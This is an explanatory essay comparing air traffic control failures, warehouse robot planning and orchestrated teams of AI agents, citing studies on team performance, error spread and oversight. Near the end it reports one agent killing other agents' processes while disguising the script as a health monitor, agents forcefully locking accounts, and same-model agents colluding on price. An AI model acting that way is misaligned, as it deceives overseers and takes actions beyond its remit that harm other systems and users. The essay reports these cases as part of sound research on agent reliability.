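When the computers stopped, controllers still had flight data for the next four hours. The data started going out of date immediately, as flights changed their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff could type in the changes, but with seven terminals they could process only about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. They used most of that capacity to update flights already in the air.

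NATS therefore limited the number of flights, in steps. The times below come from the inquiry and from NATS's own final report.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers stop |
| 11:00 | Limit of 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand |
| 12:30 | Limit of 60 an hour |
| 12:32 | Stored data run out |
| 12:39 | Engineers contact the supplier |
| 13:00 | Limit of 30 an hour |
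| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to lift the limits |
| 18:03 | Last limit ends |

About three-quarters of the day's planned flights still operated. The limits lasted seven hours and did not apply to aircraft already flying or coming from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

The disruption was still severe, affecting more than 700,000 passengers by the Civil Aviation Authority's estimate. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some did not get home until the end of the week, because other flights were already nearly full. If aircraft have 180 seats and are usually 90 per cent full, each has 18 spare seats, so rebooking the 162 passengers from one cancelled flight fills nine others.

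NATS estimated that a larger manual fallback would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to provide 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. The extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure of this size every seven to nine years, and most of the savings would go to airlines and passengers rather than to NATS. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified. NATS also warned that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors.

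### Holding aircraft on the ground

The limits worked through ground holding, which keeps an aircraft at its departure airport until there is room along its route. Eurocontrol gives each affected flight a take-off time that keeps traffic within the limit. An aircraft can wait safely at an airport for hours, but once airborne it has to land before its fuel runs out.

Controllers have to start holding flights well before the fallback is overwhelmed. An aircraft that left an airport three hours from UK airspace at 10:59, a minute before the first limit took effect, would have reached UK airspace at about 14:00. By then, the stored data had been gone for nearly an hour and a half and the limit was 30 flights an hour. If NATS had waited until the data ran out at 12:32 to limit flights, another hour and a half of departures from that airport would already have been in the air.

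Storing more data would not have let NATS wait much longer before imposing limits. NATS told the panel that it would need them after about two hours anyway, because by then there would be too many changes to type in.

Ground holding also made NATS's manual fallback safe. The fallback could process less than a tenth of the usual number of plans, but NATS could reduce the number of flights to match. In the earlier road example, the fallback had two-thirds of the coordinated capacity, yet the queue grew because cars kept arriving.

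### Failures in 2025 and 2026

A backup works much better when it does not share the primary system's fault. On 30 July 2025, NATS resolved a radar problem by quickly switching to its backup (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). NATS reduced traffic during the switch, so airlines still had to cancel or delay hundreds of flights.

A longer failure followed on 8 September 2026. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) blames a previously unknown defect in old software, which corrupted data in its central flight data system when several events coincided. The defect had a window of about one millisecond, according to Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*. The link to the London control centre then disconnected automatically, as designed, to contain the error.

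Controllers there could still see aircraft on radar and talk to them, but they had to arrange handovers to neighbouring centres by hand. NATS restricted traffic and handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the expected 8,000 or so. This time, airport space limited ground holding. More aircraft were landing than taking off, so airports filled up and some inbound flights had to divert. This resembles spillback between city junctions.

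NATS found no connection between the new failure and the one in 2023. By March 2026, the organisations responsible had completed 32 of the inquiry's 34 recommendations, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026). That work could make a repeat of 2023 less likely, but controllers still depended on one central source of flight data. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK Transport Secretary Says NATS Air Traffic Failure Was ‘Avoidable’* that the transport secretary called the new failure avoidable and ordered an independent investigation.

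A different kind of failure occurred in the United States on 13 November 2026, when a technician installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and set off a flood of messages across the national air traffic network. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times on both the main and backup lines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

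This failure cascaded from one site rather than arising from a fault that many sites already shared. The backup lines gave little protection because the flood reached them too. The head of the FAA blamed a bad installation on a flawed fibre line, while the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Mixing equipment usually protects against common-mode failure, but if L3Harris is right, it helped to cause this failure.

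### Finding paths for thousands of robots

In a typical robotic warehouse, robots carry shelves to workers and take the shelves away after the workers have picked out the goods. The planning software divides the floor into cells and gives each robot a path with a timetable. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at the same time, and neighbouring robots may not swap cells, because they would collide head-on. The timetable resembles an intersection manager's table of tiles and times, but it covers the whole floor, and the planner also chooses the routes.

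Finding a path for one robot is easy. The planner treats each cell at each moment as a separate place, excludes the ones other robots have reserved, and searches for the fastest route through the rest.

Planning for all the robots together is much harder. At each step, a robot can move in one of four directions or wait, so *n* robots have up to 5ⁿ combinations of moves. Ten robots have almost 10 million, and a hundred have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Finding the plan with the least total travel time is NP-hard, like the junction scheduling problems described earlier.

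Many planners therefore route the robots one at a time, and each new path has to avoid those already reserved. This is fast, but a bad order can leave a robot with no path. Suppose robot B needs to leave a dead-end aisle that robot A needs to enter. If the planner routes A first, A may drive in and trap B, whereas routing B first only makes A wait a few seconds. The priority-based search that Li and colleagues adapted for road junctions looks for a better order when it finds such a conflict.

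Warehouse robots also get a new task as soon as they finish the last one, so no plan is final. A planner can save computing time by checking for collisions only a short way ahead and replanning often, but it may then send robots into a jam it has not yet detected. Suppose two robots enter opposite ends of a narrow aisle 30 cells apart, each moving one cell a second, and the planner looks 10 seconds ahead. It detects the conflict only when they are 20 cells apart and each is five cells into the aisle. One then has to back out, along with any robots that followed it in. One-way aisles prevent this but make some trips longer.

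Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that DeepFleet, a new AI model for coordinating them, would cut the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is Amazon's own and covers normal operation, so it does not show how the fleet performs when planning fails.

### How many robots fit on a floor?

Each extra robot can carry more goods, but it also gets in the way of the others. A simple model from physics, the exclusion process, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose robots travel round a one-way loop of 100 cells, and each lap is one delivery. Each robot tries to move forward once a second on average, at random moments, and succeeds only if the next cell is empty. In the long run every arrangement of the robots is equally likely, so with *n* robots the chance that the next cell is empty is (100 − *n*) / 99, and

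moves per second = *n* × (100 − *n*) / 99.

Now suppose a central clock makes the robots step together once a second. A robot can still move only into a cell that was empty before the step. Once the robots have spread out as well as they can, the number of moves per second is *n* or 100 − *n*, whichever is smaller. The table gives both results in deliveries an hour.

| Robots on the loop | Moving at random moments | Stepping together |
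|---|---|---|
| 10 | 327 | 360 |
| 25 | 682 | 900 |
| 40 | 873 | 1,440 |
| 50 | 909 | 1,800 |
| 60 | 873 | 1,440 |
| 75 | 682 | 900 |
| 90 | 327 | 360 |

Coordination nearly doubles the maximum number of deliveries, but deliveries peak at 50 robots with or without it. Close to the peak, extra robots add very few deliveries. When the robots move at random moments, going from 40 to 50 adds 25 per cent to the fleet but only 4 per cent to deliveries, and adding another ten cancels that gain.

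A planner could avoid the decline on this loop by letting each robot enter a cell the instant the robot ahead leaves it. The loop would then run at full speed even with every cell occupied. But if one robot hesitated, the one behind would hit it or have to stop, and so would the robots further back. A platoon with very short headways has the same weakness.

These numbers come from a model. Real floors have crossings, where robots compete for the same cells, so deliveries would probably peak with a smaller share of the floor occupied. The workers' stations also limit deliveries. If each of four stations takes 10 seconds to serve a robot, together they can handle 1,440 deliveries an hour. Forty coordinated robots reach that figure, and ten more would only lengthen the queues, which could then block robots going elsewhere. The best number of robots depends on the building's layout and the planner,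 and an operator would have to find it by simulation or trial.

Traffic in a city district has a similar peak. A warehouse's single owner can park the surplus robots, but drivers decide for themselves whether to enter a district.

### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

Identical backups and shared software are a risk in all three systems. If a warehouse's planner fails, every robot in it may stop. If many warehouses depend on the same servers or receive the same faulty update, they may all stop at once. The consequences differ because not all of the vehicles have a safe place to wait.

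| | Roads | Air traffic | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reduce demand quickly? | Usually nobody, though a fleet operator can hold back its own cars | Air traffic authorities | The owner |
| Can vehicles stop safely? | Often, but they may block others | Only on the ground | Usually |
| Who bears the cost of a stoppage? | Passengers, other drivers and emergency services | Passengers, airlines and airports | Mainly the owner and its customers |

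Warehouse robots move slowly, carry no passengers and work in areas closed to the public. After a failure they can usually stay where they are until the planner restarts, and staff can remove a broken robot while the others go around it. These failures mainly delay orders. A robotaxi that stops where it is may be in front of an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco.

Aircraft cannot stop in the air, but authorities can keep most new ones from taking off. Cities generally cannot keep private cars from arriving, and cars that stop obstruct other traffic. Perimeter control, which limits how many cars enter an area, comes closest to holding aircraft on the ground, but its queues form on other public streets.

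A robotaxi operator could use ground holding by keeping cars in their depots when requests for remote help begin to rise. It would need to act early, as NATS did, because cars already on the road add to the backlog until they can park. It would also need off-street space for them.

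## What carries over to teams of AI agents run by an orchestrator?

An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task among other AI agents and combines their results, much as a warehouse planner assigns robots their paths. Each agent is a language model that works in steps, reading its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, running a search or a command, then reading the result and choosing the next step. Traffic terms such as "bottleneck", "queue" and "common-mode failure" seem to fit these teams, and experiments since 2025 make it possible to check some of these comparisons.

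### How an orchestrated team works

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of research into a company merger. The orchestrator sends one agent to look at regulation and news, another to read official filings and a third to assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator has to write a brief for each, because an agent has only the text in its own context, which doesn't include the discussion that led to its task. The three agents work at the same time. The orchestrator then compares their reports, can ask for more work where they conflict or leave gaps, and merges them into one answer.

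A single agent would read the same sources one after another, but it would have everything in one memory. In a team, every brief and report is a summary that may leave out a detail another agent needs.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and response. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An orchestrated team is therefore easier to run than a team of peers.

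### A thousand agents on one proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers whose task was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from an earlier machine-checked proof. It told the lead to split up the work and the helpers to expect assignments, and let the agents decide how to organize themselves beyond that.

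Each agent ran on its own small virtual machine without internet access. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. They submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where an automatic grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

The earlier proof, from September 2026, took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and about 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), that proof had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The larger team used a third of the tokens, or about 2 million per agent, and its proof was a seventh as long. That team also had a newer model and those 47 results to start from, so the number of agents does not explain all of its speed.

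In an earlier setup, Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the first attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A shared graph of which statements still needed proof solved that problem.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports a smaller success on a different task. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, for $20,000. Like the proof, a compiler can be tested without human judgement, in this case by seeing whether it builds the Linux operating system, but most work that companies give to agents is harder to check.

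### Does a team do better than one agent?

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. Every design had the same tools and total budget.

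The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate for two of the designs.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

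Excluding the financial analysis tasks, the orchestrated team did about 15 per cent worse on average than a single agent. Financial questions split naturally into parts, but crafting does not because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did any necessary work.

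Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 further comparisons, each using the best of the four team designs. It is less reliable for orchestrated teams. On command-line tasks, the single agent was well below the threshold, but the orchestrated team still did worse.

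Later work has mostly confirmed the drawbacks of teams. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Its success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the typical cost.

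But that team had a serious defect. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent departed from about three-quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change data. The result is evidence against this design, but weaker evidence against orchestrators in general.

Coordination still takes many extra tokens and more time with newer models. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), which used GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, teams wrote 23 times as many tokens as single agents. Even though a team can work in parallel, teams typically took 1.8 times as long as single agents with one model and four times as long with the other.

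*WybeCoder* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its agents write programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs are correct, and the team splits each proof into smaller goals. Until a team had made about 1,200 calls to the model, giving it more computing worked better than starting a second team. For agents that worked in sequence, the corresponding limit was about 22 calls.

Token budgets probably explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so each agent in a team of four had about 1,200. They concluded that agents in teams larger than three or four have too few tokens left for reasoning. Each agent in the Fermat run had more than a thousand times as many tokens, and the run also had a task that splits well and a reliable checker.

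Findings about agents can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around an agent is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these stop being true as models improve. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison date from 2025, so its results may not hold for newer ones.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks. The teams failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories:

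- **System design**, such as an agent disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps or losing the history of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents**, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring what another agent reported.
- **Verification**, such as accepting a result without an adequate check.

Those failure rates are out of date because they come from older models, such as GPT-4o. The categories of failure have lasted better, partly because many of the faults lie in how the team is organized. The same models did better when their teams had better design and checking. The categories also depend on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues' teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some failures, such as repeated steps, do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private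 context. Other failures then appear, such as an agent delegating work and never using the result.

An orchestrator that checks reports catches some mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent left out something it needed from earlier in the task in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for an orchestrated team. The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, taken from logs of the agents' activity, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agents already failed on 53 per cent of tasks.

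For failed tasks, the ratio is

(share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks one agent fails).

Using the average success rates, this ratio is 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent teams and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 for orchestrated ones. An orchestrator therefore seems to cancel the harm of dividing the work, but it doesn't make the team more reliable than one agent.

### How one false statement spreads

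*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false statement in a team much as epidemiologists treat an infection. Each agent has some level of belief in it, passes it on at a rate β and corrects it at a rate δ. The falsehood grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whose messages.)

For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with *n* agents who do not talk to one another, ρ(A) is √*n*. If all the agents in a team read one another's messages, ρ(A) is one less than the number of agents. Suppose a team has ten members, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. With an orchestrator and nine agents, βρ(A) is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is below δ, so a falsehood dies out. If everyone reads everything, βρ(A) is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which is above δ, so the falsehood spreads. The orchestrated team is safe only while it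 is small, because with 36 agents under the orchestrator βρ(A) reaches 0.6. As with string stability in a platoon, the same small disturbance can fade in one arrangement and grow in another.

In the paper's experiments, a single falsehood could become the whole team's consensus, and it did more damage when it entered at a central position such as the orchestrator's. The falsehood became harder to correct over time because the agents had built further work on it. Detecting it did not reliably contain it unless the system also rolled back the affected work or isolated the agents involved. However, an undisguised falsehood had almost no effect in most settings, so ordinary mistakes may spread less readily than deliberate falsehoods.

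### Is the orchestrator a bottleneck?

Some evidence supports comparing vehicle fleets to teams of AI agents, but less than the idea's popularity suggests. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If 999 agents each send the orchestrator a 1,000-token report, it must read about a million tokens before making a decision. If each agent asks one question an hour and each answer takes 10 seconds, the orchestrator needs nearly three hours to answer an hour's questions.

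*MonoScale* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a program that chooses an agent for each task. It predicts that context length will become the main limit at hundreds or thousands of agents, and suggests first choosing a small group of suitable agents. This is a forecast, since the main experiments stopped at ten agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the effect of team size on building applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while total tokens kept rising. These results show the team size at which coordination starts to increase token use per agent, but they do not separate the orchestrator's share from that of the other agents.

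Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better on web research than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, in all three families of models. This result suggests that the orchestrator is not the weak point in small teams.

The Fermat team got past the limit by keeping most communication away from the lead agent. Helpers could claim tasks and find one another's results in the database, so the arrangement was closer to the layered control of city junctions than to a manager that approves every crossing. This works only if the tasks are fairly independent. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave agents interdependent tasks, even an agent acting as chief executive could not keep order.

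### The same model in every agent

Robotaxis that share software can all make the same mistake, and so can agents that share a model. Suppose three agents check a piece of work and each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they all miss the same errors, the second and third checks catch nothing new, and one error in ten still gets through.

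There is direct evidence that agents built on the same model behave alike. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* that such agents varied little in their decisions in Anthropic's experiments and sometimes converged on the same choice. When they competed on price, they could collude through public signals, without exchanging messages. Nobody seems to have measured how often this similarity makes a whole working team fail at once.

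Mixing models is the obvious defence, but it has a drawback, as it does in air traffic control. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams without one scored 2 points higher. However, these averages cover ordinary tasks, and a second model is mainly useful for protecting against a rare error that agents running the same model would share.

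The Fermat team had a better defence in the Lean grader, which is not a language model and does not share a language model's blind spots. But all 1,000 agents still shared a gateway to the model, the database and the repository, so a fault there could have stopped them all. Their submitted work would have been saved, and unlike stopped vehicles, they would not have blocked anyone.

### Agents that trust the team over their own evidence

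Cars in Dresner and Stone's junction ignore apparent near misses because the manager has cleared their path. The equivalent would be an agent that notices a problem but continues because the orchestrator told it to. There is good evidence of similar behavior, but it concerns the influence of fellow agents more than that of orchestrators.

Anthropic gave the agents in a group different pieces of evidence and asked the group for the best answer. According to 一水, agents believed other agents that lied, and they followed the majority even when one agent held the decisive fact. 冷眸 reports that groups chose correctly at most about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the evidence. Telling agents to be more suspicious did not solve the problem, because they then dismissed other agents that were right.

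*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two similar cases in forecasting. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases show that the failure happens, but not how common it is.

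Yang and Shi designed their team so that the database agent could not refuse an order. The team did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database than a single agent did. A test in which workers could object would show whether obedience was the reason.

### Reviewers, and the work that finds them

Agents' work could pile up waiting for human review, as requests from robotaxis can pile up waiting for remote assistants. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each code change, they can review 32 in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 50 a day, the backlog after 20 working days is 360 changes, or more than 11 days of reviewing.

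The queue behaves differently from one on a road. The manager can pause the agents without blocking anyone behind them. The reviewer can also prevent a backlog by hurrying, spending just under 10 minutes on each change, but then more mistakes get through, and they are harder to notice than a street full of stopped cars.

There is little evidence here. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten closes issues about ten times faster with agents than before, yet the number of tasks it takes on keeps rising, and human judgement has become the limit. This fits both the reviewer queue and the idea that faster work attracts more work, as faster roads attract more traffic. But it is one customer's story, told by the company that sells the agents, and it includes no measurements comparable to Duranton and Turner's across 228 cities.

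The mechanism is also only partly the same. Congestion limits traffic, but a company can usually buy more computing, so it is limited by whatever it cannot buy quickly, such as experienced reviewers. Automatic checks, where they exist, reduce the reviewers' work. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 450 working days to read the 13-million-line proof. Lean checks the proof, so people need to confirm only that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly.

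The more worrying parallel is the fallback to manual work. A department that handled 100 issues a month by hand and now handles 1,000 with agents would fall behind by 900 a month if the agents stopped. This is a hypothetical calculation, not an observed failure, and it assumes the department still has the staff who did the work before.

### Pausing, copying and undoing

The comparison with traffic is weakest when something goes wrong, because a software agent has no braking distance and blocks no road when it stops. Its operator can halt it between steps, save its state, start a copy, or return to an earlier version and run the task again. More than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs on a shared machine broke down. That failure rate would have permanently closed a road junction, but here the loss was computing time.

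Copying also makes failure easier to tolerate. An operator can give the same problem to several agents and keep the best answer, if there is a way to recognize it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and an agent that found nothing did not hold up the others. Together they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. Only 12 flaws were on both lists. The agents with the forum had searched more code and used about four times as many tokens, but within the same core directories, the two methods cost roughly the same per flaw.

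Work is harder to undo once other agents have used it. If 50 agents have read a false note, deleting it leaves its effects in all 50 contexts. The operator has to know which agents read the note and when, and rolling them all back discards good work along with the bad. *From Spark to Fire* describes a system that addresses this by recording where each claim came from, so that it can trace and withdraw whatever depends on a false claim.

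Some actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone, and an agent can take them faster than a person can react. Anthropic set three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them that their tasks conflicted. According to 一水, one agent, running Opus 4.8, wrote a script that kept killing the other agents' processes and disguised it as a system health monitor. Agents that could act quickly took forceful steps, such as locking accounts, before working out why their changes kept disappearing.

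The Fermat team could do little harm of this kind. Its agents had no internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. Agents that serve customers can't be isolated this way because they need access to real accounts. Yang and Shi cite a study of airline and retail service in which a single wrong action that changed data cut the odds of success by more than 90 per cent, while mistakes in looking things up mattered little. An operator can therefore let agents read freely and concentrate checks on the few actions that change something outside the system. In another study they cite, a checker that compared such actions with the conversation raised an airline agent's rate of consistent success by 6 to 12 points.
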